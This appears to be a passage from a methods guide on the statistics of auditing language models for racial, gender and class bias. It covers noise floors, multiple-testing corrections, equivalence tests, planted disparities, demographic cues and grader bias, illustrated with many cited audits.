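Because each of the 50 cases used one name per group, resampling cases also changed the mix of names. But each name appeared in five cases, and the bootstrap treated those cases as independent. Resampling the ten sets of names, each with its five cases, would account for this dependence but leave only ten units to resample. The issue doesn't affect the six significant results, because the prompts that produced them contained no names.

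### Flips and the noise floor

Many audits report a flip rate, the share of answers that change when the name changes. A flip rate is hard to interpret without the noise floor, the share of answers that change when the same prompt is rerun. Young and Matthews cite a study of clinical decisions in which reruns of identical prompts disagreed 2.5% to 23.7% of the time, depending on the model.

Suppose a model says yes 50% of the time for Greg and 60% of the time for Jamal. Two answers about Greg disagree 50% of the time and two about Jamal 48%, so the average floor is 49%. An answer about Greg and one about Jamal disagree 50% of the time. In general, if the probabilities of a yes are p and q,

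flip rate between names = average noise floor + (p − q)².

A 10-point gap therefore adds only one point to the flip rate, and the other 49 points are noise. The flip rate also doesn't show which group gets more yeses. But it can reveal effects that cancel in the average, such as a name that raises the chance of a yes in some cases and lowers it in others.

The reruns have to match the comparison in every respect except the name, including the seed. In the first pain study, these shares of answers changed on whether to recommend a strong opioid when only names identified the patients:

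| Model | Same name, new seed (noise floor) | Different name, same seed | Different name, new seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma3 12B | 8.3% | 7.6% | 11.8% |
| qwen3 14B | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| ministral-3 14B | 16.0% | 8.6% | 18.9% |
| llama3.2 3B | 11.0% | 2.9% | 9.2% |

The new-seed column is the fair comparison with the reruns, because the same-seed pairs share their random numbers and the reruns don't. That sharing makes the models look more consistent when the patient's name changes than when the question is simply repeated. The new-seed figure is above the floor by 3.5 points for gemma3 and 2.9 for ministral-3, and below it by 0.3 for qwen3 and 1.8 for llama3.2. The excess over the floor estimates a squared difference, which can't be negative, so chance alone must be able to shift these figures by a couple of points. In the larger second study, the typical excess across models and outcomes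 was 0.5 points and the largest was 4.2.

Measures based on rankings also need a noise floor. Yashwant and colleagues calculate the share of the original top ten that stays there after a demographic change, and apply the four-fifths threshold to it. The shares ranged from 84% to 92%, so every version passed. But the neutral version keeps 100% of its own top ten by definition, so any reshuffling lowers the share, whether or not it harms a particular group. A language model had rewritten each résumé to add the demographic details, and the new wording alone could move candidates up or down. A second neutral rewrite of the same résumés would show how much rewording alone changes the top ten.

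## Many comparisons, very small gaps and null results

The pain-treatment audit included 1,386 comparisons. If the models had treated every group alike, a 5% threshold would still have produced about 69 significant results. Large audits therefore need a correction for the number of tests. Null results also need careful interpretation, because the audit may have been too small to detect a difference.

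### How the tests multiply

Each factor in an audit's design multiplies the number of tests. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, tried four ways of reducing bias under three conditions in six models, which gives 4 × 3 × 6 = 72 tests. A second outcome, measured on four tasks, added another 4 × 4 × 6 = 96 tests.

Nyarko's audit has 42 templates, so testing each one for a racial gap and a gender gap takes 84 tests. If every true gap were zero, testing at the 5% level would produce an average of 84 × 0.05 = 4.2 false positives, whether or not the tests were independent. With independent tests, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95⁸⁴, or almost 99%. Because the templates share names, false positives would tend to occur together, so some audits would have none and others a dozen.

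*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) compared how four models answered MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, for personas of different sex, ethnicity and migrant status. It ran 720 tests, one for each combination of model, persona pair (ten) and subject (18). Only five were significant, and two remained significant after correction. Chance alone would produce 36 if each test had a false positive rate of exactly 5%. The lower count may be due to McNemar's test, which rarely reaches significance when few answers disagree.

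### Bonferroni, Holm and Benjamini-Hochberg

The set of tests that an auditor corrects together is called a family. Three corrections are common:

- **Bonferroni** divides the threshold by the number of tests, m. This keeps the chance of even one false positive in the family, the family-wise error rate, at or below 5%.
- **Holm** sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, stopping at the first failure. It gives the same guarantee as Bonferroni and never finds fewer significant results.
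- **Benjamini-Hochberg** controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It finds the highest rank i at which the p-value is no more than 0.05 × i/m, then counts that result and all those with smaller p-values as significant.

In this invented example with eight tests, six p-values are below 0.05:

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni threshold | Holm threshold | Benjamini-Hochberg threshold |
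|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| 2 | 0.007 | 0.0063 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
| 3 | 0.015 | 0.0063 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| 4 | 0.028 | 0.0063 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| 5 | 0.030 | 0.0063 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| 6 | 0.040 | 0.0063 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| 7 | 0.450 | 0.0063 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| 8 | 0.800 | 0.0063 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Bonferroni keeps one result, Holm two and Benjamini-Hochberg five. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the fourth result, even though it misses its own threshold, because the fifth meets its threshold.

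The Bonferroni and Holm corrections are valid under any dependence between the tests. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) relies on this when it applies a threshold of 0.05/9 to nine bootstrap p-values per model. Benjamini-Hochberg requires either independence or a form of positive dependence, and the latter is plausible when tests share names.

Its guarantee is also weaker. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) corrected 166 tests this way, and 77 remained significant. On average, up to about four of those would be false, but the procedure does not identify which ones. That is acceptable for choosing which templates to investigate further. An auditor who intends to accuse a company of bias based on one template should use Holm.

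The family has to include every test the auditor ran, reported or not. Chandrahas reanalysed the published MMLU scores of nine models, which form 36 pairs. After a Holm correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant, although each would have been significant on its own by the usual formula. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026) corrected its word-level tests within each comparison but not across its nine domains, its models and its metrics. It discloses this and treats patterns across domains as descriptive only.

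Correcting for multiple comparisons cannot fix a p-value based on the wrong standard error. Suppose responses about the same name have a correlation of 0.10, so that with 100 repeats the naive standard error is 3.3 times too small. With 42 templates, the Bonferroni correction requires a gap of 3.24 standard errors for significance. But 3.24 naive standard errors equal 0.98 correct ones, and a gap at least that large occurs by chance about a third of the time. If none of the 42 templates had a true gap, about 14 would still pass the Bonferroni test.

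Testing the wrong hypothesis can also produce false positives. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, examined 738 pairs of identities to see whether models treat a combination differently from the sum of its separate effects. Many audits flag a pair if it lies further from a reference point than either identity alone, which can happen even when the identities don't interact. For example, if a model rates women three points higher on anxiety and Muslims four points higher on depression, adding the two effects puts Muslim women five points from the reference in straight-line distance. On synthetic data with no interactions, the usual criterion, tested by shuffling identity labels, flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per data set. A method that compares each pair with the sum of its separate effects flagged an average of 0.09.

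### Intervals that hold jointly

Ordinary 95% intervals are each right 95% of the time, but a set of them is all right much less often. In one case with eight estimates, *Calibrated Horizon-Weighted Local Projection Designs for Markov Switchbacks* (2026) found that all eight intervals contained their true values only 63% to 68% of the time. Joint intervals use a larger critical value, so that all of them are right in 95% of studies. The auditor can get that value from the earlier bootstrap of the largest gap, with each gap now divided by its standard error:

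1. Calculate the gap in each template and its standard error, with names as the units.
2. Draw a resample with the name bootstrap.
3. In each template, subtract the observed gap from the resampled gap and divide by the resample's own standard error.
4. Record the largest of the 42 ratios, ignoring signs.
5. Repeat 10,000 times. The 95th percentile of the recorded ratios is the critical value, c.
6. Give each template an interval of c standard errors on either side of its gap.

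A template's gap is significant after correction for all 42 templates if its interval excludes zero. Dividing by the standard error keeps one noisy template from widening the intervals for all the others.

Bonferroni intervals are simpler, with a critical value of 3.24 for 42 tests, but they ignore the correlation between templates. *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* (2026) notes that they are wider than intervals based on the largest ratio, at least in large samples. The saving may be small. Under the variance components assumed earlier for Nyarko's audit, chance errors in two templates' gaps have a correlation of about 0.46, and c would be about 3.1. If the correlation were 0.8, c would fall to about 2.8. (These values assume normally distributed ratios. With 20 names per group the tails are heavier, and the Bonferroni value itself rises to about 3.5.)

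The auditor can gain some power by testing in steps. *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018) describes the Romano-Wolf procedure, which sets aside the templates that are already significant, recalculates c for the rest, and repeats until no more are significant. The procedure improves on the single-step bootstrap just as Holm improves on Bonferroni.

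Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, use both kinds of guarantee. They calculate joint bounds from the largest rescaled disparity to certify that a model performs adequately for many groups. When flagging groups that may suffer harm, they control only the false discovery rate, because they consider a false alarm less serious than a false certificate of fairness. In one example, they used data on 6,781 defendants to test whether a tool that predicts reoffending had a false positive rate at least five points above average for each of 58 groups. Their bootstrap resamples single records, each from a different person, so a name audit would have to resample names instead.

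### Gaps too small to matter

A p-value measures how hard a gap is to explain by chance, not how large the gap is. If the software-developer claim covers only the 40 names in the audit, about 2,300 repeats per name would reliably detect a gap of $100, or 0.13% of the suggested salary, and more repeats would detect a gap of $10. Two lists of names, like Coleman's sets of nouns and verbs, almost never have exactly the same average, so with enough responses nearly every audit of fixed names would reject the hypothesis that the gap is exactly zero.

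The largest audit of this general kind, *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026), has 1.9 billion data points. It put the names of 984 politicians, 228 countries and 1,200 companies into otherwise identical sentences. To avoid inflating significance, it averaged all the scores for each name before testing, so the sample size was the number of names.

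That gives the right units, but with 1,200 companies a test can still detect small differences, so they also report standardized gaps and call anything below 0.2 negligible. They divide by the standard deviation of the names' averages, which is usually much smaller than that of single answers, so a gap of 0.2 on their scale can be tiny in practice. A cut-off in dollars or callbacks per 100 applicants is easier to defend, because the auditor can say what it would mean for an applicant.

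### The equivalence test

An auditor cannot conclude that a gap is negligible just because a test failed to find one. An earlier version of *JudgeSense* (2026), a study of how rewording affects models that grade text, covered three models and reported no effect on a factuality task. With 24 models, only four estimates fell within the study's threshold for a negligible effect, and ten came from samples too small to detect effects of the estimated size.

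The equivalence test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that the gap is at least as large as some margin, and the data have to show otherwise. The method comes from drug regulation, where Schuirmann introduced it in 1987 for showing that two products act alike. For a margin of M dollars it works as follows:

1. Choose M before collecting data.
2. Test whether the true gap could be as low as −M, by dividing (gap + M) by the standard error.
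3. Test whether it could be as high as M, by dividing (M − gap) by the standard error.
4. Conclude that the gap lies within the margin only if both ratios exceed the one-sided 5% critical value, which is 1.645 in large samples.

This gives the same result as checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely between −M and M. The interval is 90%, not 95%, because each of the two tests uses a 5% tail.

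*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (Huang and Hooker, 2026) turns this into three verdicts. A company passes if the interval is inside the margin and fails if the interval is entirely outside it. Otherwise the verdict is "insufficient information", which does not count as a pass. The paper takes one margin, 5% of the average price, from a draft Colorado insurance regulation.

For the $1,340 salary gap, a correlation of 0.14 between responses about one name gives a standard error of $659 and a 90% interval from $229 to $2,451. The verdict depends on the margin:

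| Margin | Verdict |
|---|---|
| $3,750 (5% of the salary) | Pass |
| $1,500 (2%) | Insufficient information |
| $200 (0.3%) | Fail |

The gap passes at the 5% margin even though it is also (just) significantly different from zero. These results are compatible because a gap can exist and still be smaller than $3,750.

An auditor who picks the margin after seeing the interval can get any of these verdicts. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) justified its margin of five percentage points by noting that its tiers of models differed by 30 to 48 points, and repeated the tests with margins of three and seven. Without a margin fixed in advance, an auditor can still report the smallest margin at which the test would have passed. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures "exclusion bounds", which rule out larger effects but don't establish that smaller ones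 are negligible. One of its estimates was −0.08 standard deviations, but the bound was 0.43, so the paper treats that result as inconclusive.

In an equivalence test, a standard error that is too small can lead an auditor to conclude that a gap is negligible when it isn't, whereas in an ordinary test it can lead them to report a gap that doesn't exist. If the observed salary gap had been zero, the naive standard error of $171 would have supported a claim that the true gap is within $281 of zero. With a standard error of $659, the auditor could claim only that it is within $1,111.

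Showing equivalence also takes a large sample. If the true gap is zero, the margin has to be about 2.9 standard errors for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test. (Huang and Hooker's planning formula implies 2.5, but it considers only one edge of the margin, and a margin of 2.5 standard errors would give only a 60% chance.) With 20 names per race and the standard error of $650 used earlier, the smallest margin that gives an 80% chance is about $1,900. A margin of $750, or 1% of the salary, would require about 130 names per race.

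### Planted disparities

A Bonferroni correction for testing 42 templates raises the smallest gap that an audit can reliably detect in any one template from about 2.8 standard errors to about 4.1. With a standard error of $659, that is an increase from $1,850 to $2,700.

These figures assume that the analysis works as intended. To check, the auditor can plant a known gap in the data:

1. Subtract the observed gap from every response in one group, so that no gap remains.
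2. Shuffle the group labels between names, moving each name with all its responses.
3. Add a fixed amount, such as $1,500, to every response in one of the new groups.
4. Run the full analysis and record whether it finds a gap.
5. Repeat with many shuffles and several amounts, including zero.

The share of positive results at a gap of zero is the false positive rate, and the share at $1,500 is the chance of detecting a gap of that size. Rahul and colleagues ran a similar check, in which their method recovered 84% of planted interactions, compared with 32% for the usual criterion with a corrected null. But when they rounded the synthetic answers to a four- or five-point scale, the method gave at least one false flag in 20% of data sets instead of the intended 5%, because rounding itself makes two effects look as if they interact.

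A gap planted in recorded answers tests only the analysis. It would be recovered even if the model had never noticed the names.

### An audit with 36 planned comparisons

Vohra and Ravikiran used most of these tools in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They set out to test a finding from *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), in which 14 models assessed requests for charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when they rated requests one at a time, but penalised some groups when they ranked requests side by side. If that reversal is general, the format of an audit can determine which group a model seems to favour.

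Vohra and Ravikiran looked for racial and gender bias in hiring, lending and medical triage. They combined 12 applications in each domain with 40 full names, five for each combination of four races and two genders. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applications in sets of four, with ties allowed. They made 40,726 requests in total.

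The single primary test, chosen before data collection, was whether the hiring gap for Black names reversed between rating and ranking. The gap differed by 0.01 standard deviations between the two formats, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. There were also 36 planned comparisons, covering three domains, three formats and four groups (Black, Hispanic, Asian and female names). None was significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction.

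One comparison, in lending, came close to significance. Black names scored 0.045 points higher than White names, with an interval from 0.016 to 0.074, which implies a p-value of about 0.0024. That is above 0.0014, the lowest threshold in a family of 36 comparisons. In a family of only the 12 rating comparisons, the lowest threshold would be 0.0042 and the result would have been significant. The null result is credible because the researchers fixed the family in advance, but it is not evidence that the lending gap is zero.

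The equivalence tests say more. As margins, the researchers used the gaps that Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points for Black names and 0.067 ranking positions for Asian names. Both tests concern Black names in hiring:

| Outcome | Estimated gap | Detectable gap | Margin | Smallest margin that passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 0.047 points | 0.064 | 0.090 | 0.084 |
| Ranking, original data | 0.03 positions | 0.251 | 0.067 | 0.174 |
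| Ranking, with extra data | 0.008 positions | 0.074 | 0.067 | 0.052 |

The rating gap is therefore slightly smaller than Lukk's. The original ranking data were inconclusive, so the researchers expanded the sample to five times its original number of sets, and it passed the test. They acknowledge deciding to do this after seeing the first estimate. The smallest detectable ranking gap was 0.132 positions in lending and 0.232 in triage, so a penalty of 0.067 could have gone unnoticed in either. The ranking test also provides no evidence about Asian names, the group for which Lukk found the penalty.

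To test the analysis, the researchers planted gaps in the triage rankings:

| Planted gap | Recovered gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the sizes of the planted gaps, but only the two larger gaps are distinguishable from zero. The method can thus find large disparities, but the disputed ones are small. The researchers also reran Lukk's aid requests and got gaps in the same directions as the published ones, although both intervals included zero.

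The pooled ranking analysis clusters by set of applications, so its interval applies to other sets of applications with the same 40 name pairs. An earlier version with a term for each name gave an interval five times as wide on the extra data as on the original data. The researchers attribute this to the overlap between name and race. Elsewhere they estimate that results vary very little between names, with a standard deviation of 0.004. If so, other names would give much the same result. But that estimate is uncertain because there are only ten name pairs per race, and so the bound for names in general is uncertain too.

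The most instructive result was an apparent racial gap that turned out to be a mistake. To test whether wording mattered, the researchers reworded the rating instruction twice and reran a subset of the hiring applications. Under one new wording, Black names averaged 3.01 and White names 3.43, an apparent gap of −0.32 standard deviations (interval −0.42 to −0.22). The new wording seemed to have turned a slight advantage for Black names into a clear penalty.

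The two groups had different applications because the schedule for the subset paired each application with a fixed selection of names. This can happen when a program steps through 12 applications and 40 names at the same time. Both numbers are divisible by four, so each application is paired with only every fourth name. If the list of names cycles through the groups in order, some groups never appear with some applications. The applications paired with Black names in the subset had averaged 2.96 under the original wording, and those paired with White names had averaged 3.39.

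When the researchers compared the groups on the same applications, the effect of the new wording was −0.01, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.06. A fresh run that gave each application the same number of names from every group also found no effect. The earlier estimate of −0.32 had a narrow interval far from zero, and no correction for multiple tests would have made it non-significant. A table of groups by applications would have shown the problem before anyone calculated a gap.

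Vohra and Ravikiran concede several other limits. Names signal race only weakly and also suggest social class. Twelve applications per domain and five models are small samples, and the equivalence bounds don't account for variation between runs. They also allowed ties in the rankings, so the reversal might still appear in audits that forbid ties.

### What an audit should report

The example entries below are for the software-developer question and again assume a correlation of 0.14 between responses about one name.

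| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target population | First names like these, with the surnames Washington and Becker, in this template |
| Names, templates and repeats | 20 names per race, 1 template, 100 repeats |
| Resampled unit | Whole names, within each race |
| Number of resamples | 10,000 |
| Gap with 95% interval | $1,340 ($10 to $2,670) |
| Correction | None if this was the one planned test, otherwise Holm over all 42 templates |
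| Smallest detectable gap | $1,850 for one test |
| Equivalence margin, if any | $3,750, fixed before data collection |

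## Errors that no standard error measures

The interval of $10 to $2,670 for the salary gap accounts for how the result might have differed with other first names. It does not account for anything the auditor kept the same throughout, such as signalling race by name instead of dialect, or using a single model to grade every answer. Every resample contains these same choices, as it does the surnames Washington and Becker, so the standard error does not include their effects.

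### Random and systematic error

Random error changes from one sample to the next and averages out as the sample grows. Systematic error pushes every sample the same way. If a fixed feature of the audit shifts the gap by B, the typical error of the estimate is

√(B² + SE²),

where SE is the standard error. More data shrink only the second term.

Suppose such a feature adds $500 to the salary gap, and the names' long-run averages have a standard deviation of $2,000, as in the earlier examples.

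| Names per race | Repeats per name | Standard error | 95% intervals that contain the true gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | $650 | 88% |
| 200 | 10 | $260 | 51% |
| 2,000 | 10 | $82 | almost none |

The typical error falls from $820 to $507 as the audit grows, but the interval narrows much faster. The −0.32 gap that vanished in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit was an error of this kind.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, splits the error of tests in which language models grade answers. In simplified form, with N test items, V wordings of the instructions, M graders and R repeats, the variance of an average score is

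σ²(item)/N + σ²(wording)/V + σ²(grader)/M + interactions + σ²(repeat)/(NVMR).

If an audit uses only one grader, adding items does not reduce the error from that grader, as in Anand's analysis of judge models. We also cannot estimate the size of that error from the data.

Messing estimated these terms for a safety benchmark, using three graders and 141 answers from four models. The choice of grader accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Another 16.7% came from graders disagreeing about particular answers, while the wording alone contributed less than 0.5%. Using three graders and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. In this example and another on political ideology, the usual standard error was 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected one.

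A second experiment used 4,676 pairs of chatbot answers, with three graders and five wordings. Messing checked how often an interval from one grader and one wording contained the average over all 15 combinations. Coverage was reasonable with 100 pairs but only 78% with 2,000.

The 43.8% does not apply to name audits, because a grader's general harshness cancels in the gap, just as a template's effect does. Name audits are affected instead by how much the gap itself differs between graders or between cues. A cue is the feature of a prompt that signals a group, such as a name, a dialect or an explicit label. With C cues, the variance of the gap gains a term σ²(gap by cue)/C, which an audit with one cue cannot estimate.

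Auditors choose a few cues deliberately, so treating them as a random sample makes little sense. Messing treats the model and the temperature as fixed for the same reason, and recommends reporting how the result changes between settings. The method cannot show whether a test covers the right material. In Messing's example, a toxicity benchmark that omits coded hate speech would give precise but incomplete estimates.

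### Four ways to signal the same group

*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) compared demographic cues in 14.8 million prompts. In each prompt, a user asks for advice about symptoms, a starting salary or a legal problem, and the right answer does not depend on race or gender. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2.

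The researchers also asked each model to guess the user's race, with "unknown" as an option. The last three columns give the share of prompts with a Black cue in which the model answered "Black":

| Cue | What the prompt contains | Llama | OLMo | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | A note that the user is, for example, a Black man | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | The request in African American Vernacular English (AAVE) | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
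| Name | A note giving the user's first name, from one of three lists | 4.7–11.2% | 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Dialog history | An earlier chatbot conversation with a real user from the group | 0.1–1.7% | 0% | 0.2% |

For every prompt, Tonneau and colleagues measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the no-cue answer, then correlated these shifts between cues. The shifts from the three name lists correlated at about 0.99, although the lists shared few names. Names and explicit labels correlated at 0.84, and dialect correlated with the other cues at only 0.49.

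The 0.99 correlation between lists does not establish that they would give the same racial gap. The shifts caused by Black names and by White names also correlated at about 0.99, so much of what the lists share is the model's reaction to any name.

To measure bias, the researchers divided the average outcome for Black users by the average for White users. The table gives the lowest and highest ratio that any cue produced:

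| Task | GPT-5.2 | Llama | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | 0.993–1.077 | 0.983–1.025 | 1.001–1.075 |
| Legal | 0.959–1.024 | 0.950–1.000 | 0.984–1.063 |
| Salary | 0.999–1.018 | 0.994–1.015 | 0.920–1.006 |

In eight of the nine combinations, two cues gave ratios on opposite sides of 1, and their bootstrap intervals did not overlap. The same was true for gender in eight of nine combinations.

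This criterion shows that two cues disagree, but not that both gaps are real. For Llama's legal advice, the highest ratio rounds to 1.000, so one cue gives a 5% penalty and the other practically no gap. Only three of the nine combinations have racial gaps of at least 1% in both directions, and only two have such gender gaps.

The intervals may also be too narrow. Neither the paper nor its appendix states which units the bootstrap resampled, only that the ratios pool responses across random seeds. In the salary task, each of the two open models gave 15,000 responses per name. If the bootstrap drew single responses, an intraclass correlation of 0.001 between responses about one name would make the standard error four times too small for a claim about names in general. The problem is worse for dialog histories, because each dataset supplied only 50 conversations per group of users. One conversation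 was about reparations for African Americans and another about Coke and Pepsi, so differences in topic alone could produce a gap between groups.

*Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) provides better evidence that the cue can reverse a gap. Nineteen models read short texts and answered yes or no to whether the person was hireable. Black names raised the share of yes answers by an average of 3.1 percentage points compared with White names, and the share rose in all 19 models. Writing the text in AAVE instead of standard English lowered the share by 30.5 points, and it fell in all 19 models. The dialect tests used the 15 pairs of texts, not the thousands of responses, as the units of analysis.

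Comparing answers across dialects does not isolate race, because dialect also signals formality and region. In the audit by Tonneau and colleagues, OLMo never classified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect produced larger gaps in OLMo's answers than in those of either other model. A cue can evidently change a model's answers even if the model does not identify the group when asked.

Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) compared six cues in seven models in *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, and they also warn against drawing conclusions from a single cue. The remedy is to use several cues and report each one's gap with its own interval. Pooling the gaps can hide disagreement between cues. The average of Törnberg's two hireability gaps, one for names and one for dialect, is −13.7 points, which describes neither gap.

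With dialog histories, auditors should resample conversations instead of names. Even then, the range of results across four cues does not limit what a fifth might show. Auditors should favour cues that the deployed system will encounter, which are names for a résumé screener and mostly writing style for a chatbot.

### What a name signals besides race

Names also signal social class, age and other traits. The name bootstrap allows for variation in these traits among the names within a group. But if the Black names in an audit signal a lower class on average than the White names, any effect of that difference becomes part of the measured gap.

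*How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) asked 7,881 people in the United States which race they associated with various names. In New York birth records, about 92% of boys named DaQuan or Jabari had Black mothers, with the same share for each name, but 13% of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 57% of the Jabaris'. Respondents identified Black names as Black 91.8% of the time when the names came from the quarter with the least-educated mothers, and 59.5% of the time when they came from the quarter with the most-educated mothers. They identified White names as White more often when the mothers were more educated, 64.0% of the time for the least-educated quarter and 75.7% for the most-educated.

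Choosing the most recognisable names, as Salinas and colleagues did, therefore tends to widen the class difference from both sides. Adding qualifications to the prompt may not remove it. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues told survey respondents what degree a named person held. Respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower social class. An Ivy League degree made the difference much smaller but did not remove it.

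An auditor can instead match the lists, so that Black and White names have similar ratings for class. Elder and Hayes (2023), in *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names*, provide ratings of 336 first names on 26 characteristics. These vary widely even among names of the same race and gender, which gives the auditor some choice. Matching has several costs, however:

- The class ratings of Black and White names overlap little, so the matched names are unusual for their groups.
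- Black names that suggest a higher class also signal race less clearly. A Black surname helps, but Gaddis found that only nine of the 1,000 most common surnames in the United States belong mostly to Black people.
- Matching on class leaves other traits free to differ, such as a name's age and popularity, which Bhetwal and colleagues found to matter more than its race.

Matching names on perceived class also changes what the audit measures. A job applicant named DaQuan who loses an interview is harmed whether the model reacted to race or to class, so an audit of the harm to people with such names should not match on class. An audit of race alone should, but Crabtree and colleagues note that this assumes perceptions of race do not cause perceptions of class. If they do, matching removes part of the effect of race.

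A class signal doesn't always affect decisions. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) tested eight models with ten elite Chilean surnames, ten common ones and ten rare ones, which were included to separate the effect of status from that of unusualness. All eight models linked the elite surnames to prestigious schools and universities more strongly than the rare ones. On otherwise identical applications, however, the gap between elite and common names was within 0.10 standard deviations for five models, and the results for the other three were inconclusive. Because the analysis compared applications rather than surnames, its results apply only to the 20 elite and common surnames tested. The applications also contained detailed evidence, unlike the low-context salary question.

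### Audits that models may recognise

The layout of the prompt is another fixed choice. In one task from the audit by Lukk, models divided $10,000 among several people asking for aid. When the requests differed only in names that signalled different races, the median model split the money equally every time. When the people's circumstances also differed, the median model split it equally in only 2% of prompts, and the average racial gap rose from $36 to $121.

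The models may have recognised a test of bias, or they may treat identical requests identically. Part of the increase could also be noise, because Lukk averaged the sizes of the models' gaps without their signs. Random variation therefore cannot cancel out, and an equal split has no random variation. Still, an equal split between identical requests is weak evidence of how a model will treat real requests, which are never identical.

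### Changes in the model

Companies regularly update the model behind a product name. If an update halfway through an audit turned a gap of $2,000 into one of −$2,000, the average would be zero, and its confidence interval would describe neither version. Auditors can request a dated version, record the version identifier returned with each response, and compare the gap early and late in the run. Abdullah X also kept each model with one hosting company and switched off automatic rerouting to other hosts.

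Lukk found dated versions for only some of the 14 models. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep, avoid the problem, and the three in that audit showed the same effects of prompt layout as the others. A fixed version makes an audit repeatable, but the result can still become outdated. Gao and colleagues, for example, found a reversal between a 2023 model and its successors. Users may also get different answers from those in the audit, because consumer products add their own instructions and filters to the model.

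### Bias in the grader

Many audits ask for open-ended text, such as a reference letter, and have a second model grade it. If the grader sees the name, the measured gap is the gap in the letters plus any gap that comes from the grader scoring names differently.

The grader's bias can add a large error to the measured gap. When Törnberg put different names into identical short biographies, the 19 models described people with Black names as self-disciplined 6.0 percentage points less often on average than people with White names. A grader with that bias would find a 6-point gap between two sets of letters that differed only in the names. With 20,000 letters per group, the naive standard error would be at most 0.5 points, so this false gap would be at least 12 standard errors from zero. The name bootstrap would not correct it, because the grader marks down the whole group.

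The simplest remedy is to replace each name with a placeholder before grading. Pronouns and other details can still reveal the group, and *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites evidence that the prose of résumés reveals demographic identity even without identifying details. An auditor can also swap the names in finished letters and grade them again to measure the gap that the grader itself introduces.

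Averaging over several graders removes only the errors they don't share. All 19 models that Törnberg tested rated texts in AAVE as less professional than the same texts in standard English, by 77 points on average, so a panel drawn from them would have much the same bias.

Auditors can also compare the grader's ratings with people's. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024), an audit of how chatbots respond to users' names, the automated grader agreed closely with average human ratings of gender bias. The paper leaves the use of this grader beyond gender bias to future work, and agreement on gender bias does not guarantee agreement in other areas.

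Törnberg doubts that the usual small human checks would reveal a racial bias in the grader, and a rough calculation supports this. Suppose the grader and the human raters agree on 90% of yes-or-no labels. With 100 hand-labelled letters per group, the check could reliably detect only a bias of about 13 percentage points or more. Detecting a bias of 6 points would take roughly 440 letters per group, and 2 points about 3,900. The human raters also need to not see the names, since they may share the grader's associations.
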